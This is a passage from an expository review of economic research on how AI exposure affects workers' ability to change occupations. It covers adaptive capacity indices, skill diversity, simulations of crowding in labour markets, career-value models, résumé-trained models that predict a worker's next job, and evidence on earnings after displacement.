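The transferability formula weights destinations by size and projected growth but ignores their exposure. If AI could do most of what both an office clerk and a claims clerk do, their similarity still raises both occupations' scores. If we also multiply each destination's weight by one minus its exposure, using the invented scores from the earlier map (0.60 for claims clerks, 0.35 for community health workers and 0.15 for dental assistants), the office clerk's transferability falls from 0.76 to 0.71. This correction would lower the scores of occupations that resemble exposed jobs more than unexposed ones, and raise the scores of those that resemble unexposed jobs more. It would therefore probably weaken the correlation between exposure and capacity.

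One reason to leave exposure out of the capacity index is that including it would make the two measures overlap, so part of any correlation between them would come from the formula. Advocates of preparedness would add that nobody knows which destinations will stay unexposed. But the index already relies on a forecast of destinations, because it uses ten-year growth projections. A version with several exposure scenarios would better fit the idea of preparing for any of them.

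Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, a published comment on an earlier draft, raises the more basic problem that an occupation and the people in it can fare differently. He describes his research with Kogan and others on US earnings from 1980 to 2010, which found that technologies that raised demand for an occupation still modestly lowered the earnings of people already working in it, while new entrants earned more. The losses were larger for older workers and for those who earned a lot compared with others in the same occupation and industry, perhaps because their skills were tied to the old way of working. These workers often have good savings, so the wealth component would make them look adaptable just as their expertise lost its value.

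Papanikolaou also questions the index's components. Housing is the main form of saving for many households, so he would like a version that includes it. Young workers may switch occupations more easily, but they have more future earnings to lose. A permanent pay cut of $4,200 a year costs a 30-year-old who works to 65 a total of $147,000, and a 60-year-old only $21,000. He would also base the weights on evidence of how much each characteristic helps displaced workers. Manning and Aguirre kept equal weights for simplicity. They report that the main pattern holds under many other ways of building the index, though the scores of individual occupations change more.

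Training and the state of the job market, which plainly affect how people cope, are missing as well. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who took part in US government training programmes between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only help with job search. Trainees from the more exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, a gain about 25% smaller than for trainees from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for another exposed occupation gained about $1,040. Many of the most exposed trainees had been cashiers, customer service representatives or office clerks, so low-paid clerical workers can benefit from a move when someone pays for the training. However, caseworkers rather than a lottery decided who got training, and most of the gains came from recent years with unusually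 many vacancies, so the same clerk might be much less adaptable in a recession.

### Does a broad set of skills protect workers?

An occupation's average hides differences between the people in it. Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026), in *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, measured individuals instead, using the LinkedIn profiles of about 2.4 million US workers. They linked skills that often appear on the same profiles and sorted the 16,753 skills into 12 domains, such as finance, healthcare and administration. A worker's diversity is then the effective number of domains their skills cover:

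$$D_i=\exp\Big(-\sum_c p_{ic}\ln p_{ic}\Big)$$

Here *p<sub>ic</sub>* is the share of worker *i*'s skills in domain *c*. A clerk with five skills in administration and five in finance scores 2. With nine in administration and one in finance, she scores 1.38.

They also measured specialisation. If most people who list machine learning also list statistics, but not the other way round, statistics counts as the more general skill. Workers whose skills are further down such chains count as more specialised. Very general and very specialised workers both tend to have less diverse skills than those in between. Carpanelli and colleagues therefore sorted workers into 100 groups by specialisation and divided each worker's diversity by the highest diversity in their group. They call the result the worker's position relative to the "diversity frontier".

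The study measured workers' skills in 2020–2022 and followed their careers in 2023–2025, with controls including age, education, industry and the number of skills listed. Workers with more diverse skills were more likely to move sideways into an occupation less exposed to AI, while specialisation made no detectable difference. This is direct evidence on which workers move to less exposed occupations, which the occupation-level index can't provide.

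The effect is tiny, though. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in the chance of such a move, and only a few workers in every hundred made one. The coefficient for the frontier score is larger, at 0.8 points, but for every outcome it is six to nine times the coefficient for diversity, as you would expect if the two scores measured much the same thing on different scales. The frontier score may therefore add little. Workers with higher diversity scores were also in lower-paid occupations and, after controls, were slightly less likely to add AI skills, which contradicts the paper's claim that workers near the frontier lead in adopting them. The clearest benefit of diversity was that these workers later added more skills of all kinds. But people list their own skills on LinkedIn, and those who keep detailed profiles may record more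 of what they learn.

Even a larger effect from 2023–2025 might not last, because a broad range of skills protects workers only if AI is narrow. Suppose a worker can do three kinds of work, and each has a 30% chance of being automated within ten years. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the same AI system would take over all three, the chance is 30%, the same as for someone with a single skill. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) makes this argument about automation in general, contrasting AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced human calculators but lacked the general cognitive skills that people can use in other work. AI with such skills could automate new jobs as they arise.

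The diversity score doesn't distinguish between these cases. A worker with skills in administration, marketing, finance and recruitment covers four domains, but a language model can work in all of them. A clerk who has also worked as a care assistant covers only two, but each has different obstacles to automation. A better measure of protection against AI would count the different obstacles to automating a worker's skills, such as physical work, legal responsibility or the need for a person's presence.

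It is also unclear whether employers will want workers who can do a wider range of tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that can either give several tasks to one person, whose skill in one task goes unused during the others, or split them between specialists, who lose time handing work over. If AI does most of a task and the worker only checks the result, less skill goes to waste and broad jobs become cheaper. But the firm also pays less for the time lost in handovers when the work requires less skill, which favours narrow jobs. The model doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

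AI that covers many office skills at once would also undermine the adaptive capacity index. The evidence for the index comes mostly from local layoffs, after which related occupations kept hiring. Manning and colleagues say the index may be most informative when displacement is isolated in this way. If many clerks lost their jobs together and moved into child care, which has low exposure, they could change the job prospects of everyone already working there. The number of jobs available may then matter more than any worker's savings, age or skills.

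## The case for modelling whole career paths and labour markets

Savings and transferable skills help a displaced clerk compete for a vacancy. Her chances also depend on how many other people apply, and the job's value depends partly on which jobs she can move to from it. Some researchers therefore model many workers at once, or several moves in a row. In the formula for a move's value, they let *p*, the chance of holding a job in the destination, depend on what other workers do, and they count earnings from occupations the worker might reach later.

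### When many workers make the same move

*Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019) simulates a labour market of 464 US occupations, linked by the moves people reported in the Current Population Survey between 2010 and 2017. Each occupation's link to itself has a strength of 0.55, because many people who change jobs stay in the same line of work. Its links to other occupations share the remaining 0.45 in proportion to past moves.

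The simulation runs in steps of 6.75 weeks. In each step, employers dismiss some workers and open some vacancies. Part of this is ordinary turnover, and the rest closes 16% of the gap between the jobs they have and the jobs they want. Each unemployed worker then applies for one vacancy. The chance that a worker from origin *o* applies to destination *d* is:

$$q_{od}=\frac{v_d\,A_{od}}{\sum_k v_k\,A_{ok}}$$

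Here *v<sub>d</sub>* is the number of vacancies in the destination and *A<sub>od</sub>* is the strength of the link. Suppose a clerk has a link of 0.3 to claims work, which has 1,000 vacancies, and 0.1 to dental assisting, which has 3,000. She is equally likely to apply to either, because dental assisting's extra vacancies make up for its weaker link.

Every vacancy with at least one applicant then hires one of them at random. In a large labour market, the chance that an application succeeds is:

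$$h_d=\frac{v_d}{s_d}\left(1-e^{-s_d/v_d}\right)$$

Here *s<sub>d</sub>* is the number of applications to the destination. The chance is below 100% even when vacancies outnumber applicants, because several people may apply for the same vacancy while other vacancies get no applicants.

This formula shows what happens when advisers send many clerks to one low-exposure job. Suppose dental assisting has 4,000 vacancies and 3,000 usual applicants in one step, and displaced clerks also apply. The last column assumes that conditions stay the same in later steps.

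| Clerks who apply | All applicants | Chance of a job in one step | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 70% | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 63% | 11 weeks |
| 9,000 | 12,000 | 32% | 21 weeks |
| 21,000 | 24,000 | 17% | 41 weeks |

Dental assisting has the same exposure score in every row. The first thousand clerks make little difference, but 9,000 double the search time for everyone, including trained dental assistants who have never worked in an office. If the 9,000 clerks split evenly between three occupations like dental assisting, each applicant's chance would be 52% instead of 32%. An adviser with many similar clients should therefore probably not suggest the top-ranked occupation to all of them.

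The simulation leaves out pay. In models that include it, crowding lowers wages. Koca (2025), in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, points out that an exposed worker can limit the loss by switching to the next-best occupation, but then competes with the people already there.

How much a worker gains by switching occupation depends on whether AI has also cut pay in their next-best occupation. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, places 306 occupations in a space of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, and assumes that workers substitute for one another less the further apart their occupations are. Suppose AI cuts clerks' pay by 10% but doesn't affect pay in an equally large neighbouring occupation. If workers can move freely, enough clerks will switch to spread the loss, leaving pay about 5% lower in each occupation. If AI cuts pay by 10% in both,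 nobody gains from switching and pay stays 10% lower in both. Fan finds that automation and AI cluster in occupations with similar skills. As a result, few people change occupation and the pay gaps are large.

### Why equal exposure can lead to unequal outcomes

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use the probabilities that Frey and Osborne published in 2013 to simulate automation. They treat each probability as the share of an occupation's hours that disappears, then shorten everyone's working week so that the total number of jobs stays the same. The number of jobs that employers want in occupation *o* becomes:

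$$d_o^{\dagger}=L\;\frac{e_o\,(1-a_o)}{\sum_k e_k\,(1-a_k)}$$

Here *e* is the current number of jobs, *a* is the automation score and *L* is the size of the whole workforce. If half of all hours in the economy disappear, an occupation with a score of 0.72 keeps 28% of its hours and 56% of its jobs. An occupation with a score of 0.10 keeps 90% of its hours and gains 80% more jobs. The change takes 30 years, but most of it happens within about ten.

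Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both score 0.72, so employers want to cut the same share of jobs in each. During the transition, long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks) rises by 19% among dispatchers and falls by about as much among pharmacy aides. Pharmacy aides can move fairly easily into growing occupations, while dispatchers have fewer such routes.

The results for low-exposure occupations matter more to someone choosing a destination. Childcare workers and electricians have exposure scores below 0.1, so demand for them grows. But their long-term unemployment rises, because workers from shrinking occupations can enter these jobs relatively easily, and more arrive than the extra vacancies can absorb. A low exposure score and growing demand are therefore not enough to make a destination robust.

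The links between occupations also affect unemployment across the whole economy. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' model, unemployment rises from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7%. When they let every worker move to any occupation equally easily, it rises only from 4.1% to 4.7%, and long-term unemployment hardly changes. They suspected that the difference arises because neighbouring occupations have similar automation scores, so a displaced worker's usual next jobs are shrinking too. They tested this by shuffling the scores at random across the network, and the results supported their explanation.

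### Where a job leads

An occupation is also worth more if it leads to better ones. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, measure this with "career value", the present value of the lifetime earnings a worker can expect, given their occupation and local labour market. In its simplest form:

$$CV_o = w_o+\frac{1}{1+r}\sum_d \pi_{od}\,CV_d$$

Here *w* is pay, *r* is the discount rate and π<sub>od</sub> is the chance that a worker in occupation *o* will be in occupation *d* in the next period, where *d* may be the same as *o*. Because the career value of each destination appears on the right-hand side, the formula also accounts for moves after the next one.

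The office clerk's two safer moves show how this can reverse a choice. Community health work pays $48,000 a year and dental assisting $45,000. Suppose community health work offers no promotion, while a dental assistant has a 50% chance of becoming a practice manager on $60,000 after five years. Over ten years, without discounting, community health work pays $480,000 and dental assisting an expected $487,500. If practices use AI for scheduling and billing and need fewer managers, the chance of promotion might fall to 20%. Dental assisting would then pay an expected $465,000, making community health work the better choice, even though the dental assistant's own tasks, pay and exposure have not changed.

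Petrova and colleagues estimated the chances of each move from more than 18 million résumés that people posted on job boards between 2000 and 2017, and combined them with local wage data. Between 2000 and 2016, higher wages added about $16,100 to the average career value, in 2000 dollars. Workers also became less likely to move into better-paid occupations, which reduced the average career value by $12,500. Ordinary wage statistics would include the gain from higher wages but little of the loss from reduced mobility.

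Petrova and colleagues then estimated how industrial robots affected local career values. They measured each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, and used robot adoption in Europe to isolate the part of US adoption driven by better technology rather than American labour market conditions. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered local career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. About two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages and a third from worse career paths. Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most. Petrova and colleagues suggest this is because younger workers can still change direction and the most senior are harder to replace.

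This is good evidence that automation can damage careers even when no one is dismissed, but it concerns factory robots before generative AI existed. The industry mix is only a rough guide to where firms installed robots, because adoption was more concentrated than the mix implies. People who post résumés on job boards may also change jobs more often than others.

AI is more likely to affect paths through office work. In *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, a joint report by the non-profit Opportunity@Work and Brookings, Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026) study the career paths of Americans without a four-year degree. They sort occupations into three groups. "Origin" jobs are entry-level, "Gateway" jobs connect lower-paid work to higher-paid work, and "Destination" jobs are common endpoints with higher pay. An occupation stays in the same group whichever move a worker makes.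 For example, a cashier may become a customer service representative and then a human resources assistant.

More than 70 million workers have no four-year degree, and nearly 11 million of them are in Gateway jobs with high observed exposure to AI, measured from use of Claude. Six occupations account for almost 8 million of these workers. If firms automate customer service, cashiers lose a route to human resources even if both cashiering and human resources survive, and a map that compares only those two occupations would not show the loss.

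Heck and colleagues also report that only 51% of the pathways from Gateway to Destination jobs are not highly exposed. They define a highly exposed occupation as one in the top quarter for exposure, so a quarter of occupations qualify however capable AI is. If a pathway counts as highly exposed when the job at either end does, about 44% of pathways would qualify even if exposure were scattered at random, which is only slightly below the actual 49%. The number of workers in a few clerical Gateway jobs is more worrying. Exposure may help even there, since Heck and colleagues note that AI could also close knowledge gaps and make the next job easier to reach.

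### How automation can spread up a career ladder

In these examples, AI removes a rung and the higher jobs stay the same, but automating a lower rung may also change the jobs above it. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) models how young workers choose between occupations that teach different things, where experience in one occupation builds skills for another. The paper uses career histories from LinkedIn profiles to estimate how much each occupation teaches. In the calibrated model, automating one occupation can lead firms to automate more of the occupations further up the ladder.

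Scarcity of workers is one way that part of a job can become worth automating without AI getting better at it. Suppose AI can do part of a financial manager's work for $70 an hour, but a manager costs $60, so firms leave that work to managers. AI then takes over much of what junior financial analysts do. Firms hire fewer analysts, and ten years later fewer people have the experience to become managers. Managers' cost rises to $75 an hour, and firms now save money by using AI for that part of the job.

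An occupation's own exposure score can overstate or understate the risk for someone choosing a career. Financial analysts are highly exposed, but their job can lead to management, which researchers usually rate as less exposed. Someone who gets one of the remaining analyst jobs may do very well, because few others will have the experience to move into management. But that scarcity also raises the reward for automating management, so the advantage may not last.

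No single firm has much reason to prevent this. A firm that stops hiring juniors keeps all the savings, but part of the cost falls on competitors that would later have hired some of the people it trained. A 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports that some studies find US firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors.

Gaur also finds an opposing effect, because young people can respond to automation by choosing different first jobs. In the long run this gives the economy much of its flexibility, narrows the pay gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, and evens out the gains between workers with different skills. But the adjustment takes time, and it isn't available to people already well into their careers, such as a 50-year-old clerk.

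### Why adjustment can take decades

Labour can move from shrinking to growing occupations when existing workers switch, or when new workers start in the growing occupations while older ones retire from the shrinking ones. If the growing occupations need skills close to those existing workers already have, many of them can switch, and the change takes a few years. If the skills needed are very different, most of the change has to wait for new workers.

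Suppose an economy of 10 million workers needs to move a million jobs from offices to care work. Careers last 40 years, so about 250,000 people start work each year and as many retire. If one in five newcomers chooses care instead of an office, 50,000 jobs move each year and the change takes 20 years. If 150,000 existing clerks can also switch each year, the change takes five years.

Until the change is complete, office work has too many workers and care work too few, so pay falls in office work and rises in care work. In an earlier version of the paper, Fan finds that mobility remains limited during the transition. People with very specific skills may be the slowest to leave. *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (Ek, 2025) found in Swedish records that specialists in routine occupations largely stayed and had lower wage growth than generalists.

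In basic task models, displaced workers move straight into other work, so the models leave out the years a transition can take. A worker with 15 years left before retirement may spend all of them in transition.

Slow adjustment can benefit workers who do move. A large skill distance makes the move harder, but it also keeps out competitors, so pay in the new occupation may stay high for years. Maps that rank destinations by similarity reflect only the difficulty of the move. If many people lose the same kind of job at once, the nearest safe occupation is the easiest move for all of them, so the second-nearest may be a better choice.

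### Which assumptions drive the results

These studies use different kinds of evidence about AI, but all rely on careers people had before AI could do much office work.

| Work | Evidence on automation | Evidence from past careers |
|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Scores from 2013 and 2018, read as the share of hours that disappears | Moves between occupations, 2010–2017 |
| Petrova and colleagues | Industrial robots up to 2016 | Résumés, 2000–2017 |
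| Heck and colleagues | Recorded use of Claude | Moves, wages and skill similarity |
| Gaur | A simulated shock to an occupation | LinkedIn career histories |

The network model is very sensitive to how unevenly automation affects occupations. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues replaced the Frey and Osborne scores with those of Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, total unemployment showed no noticeable change, although occupations with similar scores still fared differently. The second set of scores hardly varies between occupations. The researchers divided these scores by five, the highest possible score, to get the share of hours lost, so every occupation loses roughly 57% to 78% of its hours. Because these losses are large but similar, employers want nearly the same mix of workers afterwards, and few people have to change occupation.

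The main version of Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' model assumes that the working week shortens enough to keep the total number of jobs constant. If AI took over 90% of the hours in every occupation, the model would give the same employment as before, with everyone working a tenth of their old hours. They justify the assumption on the grounds that working hours have fallen over the long run while unemployment has shown no trend, and they also ran versions in which the total number of jobs rises or falls. But the main version can't represent the scenario that many people fear most, in which AI does most work better than people and employers need fewer of them.

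The model is also weak because it keeps the links between occupations fixed, so a clerk in 2035 can make the same moves as a clerk in 2015. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) instead let automation change which tasks matter within a job. If AI does the tasks that used to keep outsiders out of a job, people without the skills for those tasks can enter it. These new links would bring the real economy closer to the version of the model in which anyone can move anywhere, so unemployment would rise less. But many of them would lead into the exposed jobs, where more applicants tend to lower pay.

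Other simplifications affect the forecasts for particular occupations. The model fills vacancies with random applicants, so a displaced clerk is as likely to be hired as an experienced dental assistant. This overstates how easily the clerk can move and how insecure the assistant's position is. Wages don't rise where employers can't find staff, so higher pay can't attract workers or fund their training. The model also lets people move anywhere in the country for work, although about 73% of US workers live and work in the same county, according to Heck and colleagues. Crowding in a town where one state agency employs most of the clerks could therefore be much worse than in the national simulation.

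Under both sets of scores, occupations with the same exposure can have very different unemployment, depending on whether their workers can move into growing occupations. The rise in total unemployment and which occupations suffer most depend much more on the scenario. To test a particular move, someone would need to run the model with several shocks, including one in which robots take over manual work, and check whether the destination does well in each.

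## Do skill measures predict moves that succeed?

A measure of how close two occupations are helps a displaced clerk only if people can make the moves it rates as short and do well afterwards. Being able to make a move doesn't guarantee doing well after it. A model could perfectly predict that most displaced clerks take the first badly paid job they find and still be useless for advising them. Researchers have a lot of evidence on which moves happen but much less on which turn out well, and hardly any of the evidence on outcomes comes from workers displaced by AI.

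### Predicting the next job

The most accurate predictions come from models that use a worker's whole job history instead of comparing two occupations. *CAREER* (Vafa, Palikot and colleagues, 2022) uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to predict a worker's next job from earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The researchers trained the model on 24 million US résumés and then adjusted it to three much smaller surveys that represent the population better. It first estimates whether a worker will change occupation, and then which occupation a worker who does change will enter.

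They measured accuracy by perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\Big)$$

Here *p<sub>n</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the job that actually came next. If it gave 1/2 to one worker's next job and 1/8 to another's, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely jobs. Lower perplexity means better predictions. On the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), a long-running survey of American families, CAREER had a perplexity of 13.9, compared with 19.0 for a standard regression on recent jobs and a few summary statistics.

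In *LABOR-LLM*, Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024) replaced the résumé model with Llama 2, an openly available language model. They rewrote each survey respondent's history as résumé-like text and trained the model further on these texts. They also rebuilt CAREER on larger extracts from the surveys, so its scores here differ from the originals. The simple baseline counts how often people in the training data moved from the worker's last occupation to each of the others. There were 335 possible outcomes, so a model that gave each one the same probability would score 335.

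| Method | PSID, everyone | PSID, movers only | People young in 1979, movers only | People young in 1997, movers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of past moves | 14.6 | 60.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| CAREER | 8.6 | 24.5 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
| Llama 2, further trained | 8.3 | 23.0 | 29.0 | 35.9 |

The overall scores look good mainly because more than half of the observations are of people who stayed in the same occupation. For people who moved, even the best model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 23 to 36 equally likely jobs. That is still less than half the uncertainty of predictions from the simple counts.

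Neither study tested a skill distance based on O\*NET, so they don't show how such a distance would rank. They do show that a person's work history, which such a distance leaves out, helps predict the next job. Giving the language model ten past survey records instead of five lowered perplexity by 0.05 to 0.37, depending on the survey and the stage of the career. The published skill distance describes the average clerk, so it is the same for a clerk who spent three years as a care assistant and one who has only worked in offices, even though their likely next jobs differ.

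Language models without the extra training did badly. The smaller version of Llama 2 scored 362 on the PSID, worse than random guessing, partly because it assigned probability to job titles that weren't on the list. When the prompt included the list of titles and ten example careers, the best model without the extra training that Athey and colleagues tried scored 16.4 on a sample of the same survey, still about twice CAREER's score. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But a chatbot's suggestions can sound plausible without reflecting how often people make those moves.

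### Why past moves can mislead

A model trained on past moves also learns the barriers that shaped those moves. In the PSID test, perplexity rose from 8.2 to 9.2 when Athey and colleagues scrambled workers' gender, but only to 8.8 when they replaced every job title with a meaningless code and retrained the model. Gender therefore seems to have mattered more to the predictions than the meaning of the job titles, although the comparison is imperfect because they didn't retrain the model without gender. If few men became dental assistants in the past, the model will rate that move as unlikely for a male clerk, even if his skills fit and dental practices are hiring.

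The patterns also change between generations. A language model with seven billion parameters, trained only on the PSID, scored 10.5 on people who were young in 1997 (lower is better). When trained on that generation's careers, it scored 6.4. Simple counts from that generation scored 10.1, slightly better than the model trained only on the PSID. Part of the gap comes from age, because a third of the observations in the 1997 group are of people still in education. Still, both surveys cover Americans in overlapping years, and AI could change careers by more than these two groups differ.

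All the models' forecasts also become much less accurate over the longer periods that matter to someone planning a career. Vafa and colleagues trained CAREER on careers up to 2014 and forecast later jobs for the 1997 group. CAREER's perplexity rose from 10.8 two years ahead to 30.2 six years ahead, while the best rival's rose from 12.0 to 36.3, so CAREER's lead over the other models grew with time.

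The outcomes these models predict include unemployment and leaving the labour force, which together make up about a quarter of the PSID observations. A correct prediction that a worker will leave the labour force therefore counts as a success for the model. Such predictions are useful to a government that wants to know who needs help, but the fact that the most likely next step can be a bad outcome is a reason not to treat it as a recommendation.

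Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, report a much more impressive result, that the similarity between occupations' O\*NET skill profiles predicts 85% of career transitions. But they describe the 85% in two ways. The text defines it as the share of common moves that are between occupations their measure rates as highly similar (recall), while the chart's caption defines it as the share of highly similar pairs that match an observed move (precision). These can be very different. If a measure rates 100 pairs as highly similar, and 85 of those are among 1,000 common moves, its precision is 85% and its recall is 8.5%. The paper also gives no baseline, so a reader can't tell how well a cruder measure would have done.

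The test may also be circular. Chopra and colleagues credit the observed moves to O\*NET, without naming the file. The links O\*NET publishes between occupations aren't counts of moves. Dahlke, Putka and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Related Occupations for the O\*NET Program*, built the current links from similarities in tasks, knowledge and job titles. O\*NET's older *Career Changers Matrix* lists up to ten occupations to which workers "may transfer" with little extra preparation. If the test used either file, it compared one measure of similarity with another, and the 85% is not evidence about what workers do.

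*2ACT* (Mullens and Shen, 2025) uses average data for 545 occupations to study how much preparation each one requires. Occupations that need strong cognitive skills and whose workers refine work together with AI tend to require more preparation. The paper describes some combinations of skills and AI use as "skill bridges" to better jobs, but it doesn't follow any workers, so it doesn't show that a clerk who starts using AI in this way will move up.

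### What happens to earnings after a move

The better test of a skill measure is whether displaced workers who make short moves lose less. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2016 study by Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston, which found that earnings losses were 1–4% smaller when the old job's skills were 10 percentage points more transferable to the new one. If the percentages refer to former pay, a clerk who earned $42,000 would lose $420 to $1,680 less a year. That is a useful reduction, but small compared with the losses that displacement can cause.

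The direction of the move seems to matter more. Frank Neffke, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Simon Wiederhold (2024) used German work histories from 1975 to 2010 to compare workers whose workplace had closed with similar workers who had kept their jobs. Displaced workers who moved to jobs that demanded more skill caught up with the comparison group's earnings within seven years. Those who moved to less demanding jobs permanently earned less.

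This finding is awkward for maps of safer moves, which treat the skills a worker lacks as the cost of a move. The German study separates this shortage from redundancy, meaning skills that the worker has and the new job doesn't use:

$$ \text{redundancy}=\sum_j \max(0,\,q_{jo}-q_{jd})$$

The researchers used their own scales, but the idea works with the office clerk's invented ratings:

| Destination | Shortage | Redundancy |
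|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk | 1 | 0 |
| Community health worker | 3 | 4 |
| Dental assistant | 5 | 4 |

The dental assistant's job requires more new learning than the community health worker's, but both leave the same amount of the clerk's skill unused. If unused skill is what causes permanent losses, the map's emphasis on missing skill could lead the clerk to the wrong choice. Ordinary distance formulas don't show this problem because they add the two kinds of mismatch.

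However, AI could weaken the German result. When a workplace closed in 1990, a clerk who was good at record keeping and became a cleaner gave up a skill that other employers still paid for. If software takes over record keeping everywhere, that skill loses much of its value whether or not the clerk moves. Leaving it unused would then cost the clerk less than the German data suggest.

The other difficulty is selection, because people who make a move differ from those who don't. Suppose ten displaced clerks could each become a dental assistant. Compared with their next-best option, the three who used to work in care would gain $3,000 a year, and the other seven would lose $5,000. If only the three move, the data will show a $3,000 gain from this long move. But if an adviser persuaded all ten to move, they would lose $2,600 a year on average.

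Studying workplace closures solves part of this problem. Everyone loses their job at once, so it doesn't matter much who would have quit or been dismissed. But the workers still choose where to go next, and employers choose whom to hire. Someone who gets a more demanding job after a closure may have impressed the employer in ways that the records don't show. Neffke and his co-authors argue that the mismatch itself explains the differences in earnings, but only random assignment could fully rule out differences between the workers as the cause.

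### The mobility trap

The most worrying evidence for workers in exposed occupations concerns the jobs they move to. Song, Brand and colleagues, in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, studied Americans in occupations where language models, or software built on them, could speed up more than half of the tasks. They used a survey from 2018 to 2024 that asks people about their current job and their main job in the previous year, and about 24,000 people had changed occupation. The researchers classed every occupation as growing, stable or declining. For people leaving a declining occupation, the odds of entering another declining one were 5.2 times the odds of entering a growing one.

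That figure is not a count of people. It comes from a model in which each mover *k* chooses among 454 destinations, and bigger occupations attract more movers:

$$P_{kd}=\frac{D_d\,e^{u_{kd}}}{\sum_j D_j\,e^{u_{kj}}}$$

Here *D* is the size of the occupation and *u* is its appeal to the worker, which depends on the outlook for the occupation and on the worker's characteristics. For people leaving declining occupations, the odds of choosing a declining destination over a stable one are 2.44 times a reference value, and the odds of choosing a growing one are 0.47 times it. Dividing 2.44 by 0.47 gives 5.2. The same calculation for the other workers, and the actual shares of movers, give a fuller picture:

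| Occupation left | Entered declining | Entered stable | Entered growing | Model's odds, declining against growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 18% | 33% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Stable | 23% | 47% | 29% | 3.4 |
| Declining | 38% | 34% | 28% | 5.2 |

Of the people who left a declining occupation, 38% entered another declining occupation and 28% entered a growing one, a ratio of 1.4. Growing occupations have many more jobs, and adjusting for this raises the ratio to nearly 3, by a rough calculation from the paper's averages. The rest of the gap between this ratio and the published odds must come from the model's other adjustments. In the model, the appeal of each kind of destination varies with age, education, gender, ethnicity and year, so the published odds appear to describe one reference group rather than the average mover. The top row supports this reading, because the model's odds favour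 declining destinations even for people leaving growing occupations, although nearly three times as many of them entered growing occupations as declining ones.

The trap is therefore real but smaller than it appears from the headline. The odds are about 1.5 times as bad for people from declining occupations as for people from stable ones (5.2 divided by 3.4), and this ratio is the best measure of the trap. The raw shares give 1.7. Workers in declining occupations also weren't stuck in their old jobs. In a year, 10.1% changed occupation, the same as in stable occupations and slightly more than the 9.5% in growing ones.

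Song and colleagues also estimated how often a move led to a better-paid occupation, meaning one with median earnings at least 5% higher. For mid-career people with a high school education, the chance was 43% for moves from a declining occupation to a growing one and 30% for moves between declining occupations. Some of this difference arises because growing occupations pay about $71,000 on average and declining ones about $50,000, so someone who enters a declining occupation will often move down the pay scale whatever their skills. The measure also uses the occupation's median pay, not what the mover earned.

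"Declining" here means that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected fewer jobs in ten years' time. BLS forecasts the labour force and the whole economy, uses those forecasts to estimate demand and employment in each industry, and then converts the results into employment by occupation, with adjustments by its analysts for changes in technology. In the latest editions, a projected fall of 1% is enough to count as a decline. So the study shows that people move between occupations that officials expected to shrink, which may not have shrunk. Most of the projections in the study predate widespread use of generative AI.

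An occupation can be a good destination even if it is accurately projected to shrink. In 2020, BLS expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 18,300, or 10%, over the decade. It also expected about 9,700 openings a year as programmers retired or moved to other work. A displaced worker needs one opening and several years of pay, which a slowly shrinking occupation can provide.

The study doesn't measure skills, so it can't show that similar skills cause the trap. Clerks may move to other clerical jobs because they have the skills for them, because clerical employers recognise their experience, or because jobs outside clerical work require a certificate. These explanations call for different remedies.

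### Credentials, age and pay

Credentials are the most obvious alternative to skill as an explanation for why people move between some occupations and not others. In a 2020 study of US survey data, Morris Kleiner and Ming Xu found that workers with a government licence were 24% less likely to switch occupation within a year than workers without one, and that licensing also kept people out of licensed occupations. Licensed workers' pay also grew faster. A clerk who wants to become a nurse therefore faces a barrier that will protect her once she is licensed. If few people move between the two occupations in either direction, the reason may be the licence rather than a difference in skills.

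Some required credentials represent skills that matter. Being good at record keeping, for example, doesn't teach a clerk to give injections. The useful comparison is between people who have the skills for an occupation but lack the licence and people who have both.

Age matters at least as much as skill appears to in the studies of skill. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Farber, which found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. In a study of mass layoffs by Gathmann and others, workers aged 51 to 65 were still 3.4 percentage points less likely to be employed four years later, while workers under 50 had almost no lasting loss. Two clerks with the same skills and the same distance to every destination can therefore have very different prospects if one is older.

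The evidence on education is mixed. One US study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for people who hadn't finished high school. A Swedish study found that more educated workers lost less. Highly educated workers may have more to lose from leaving a firm that trained them, but their qualifications may also help them get hired elsewhere. Which effect is larger may depend on the country and on whether the researchers count people who never find work. Studies that include only people who found new jobs leave out the worst outcomes.

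Workers displaced by plant closures were less likely to switch occupation in denser labour markets, probably because they could find the same work nearby. Short moves might therefore be more common in good local markets, and the market, rather than the similarity of the jobs, might be protecting workers' pay.

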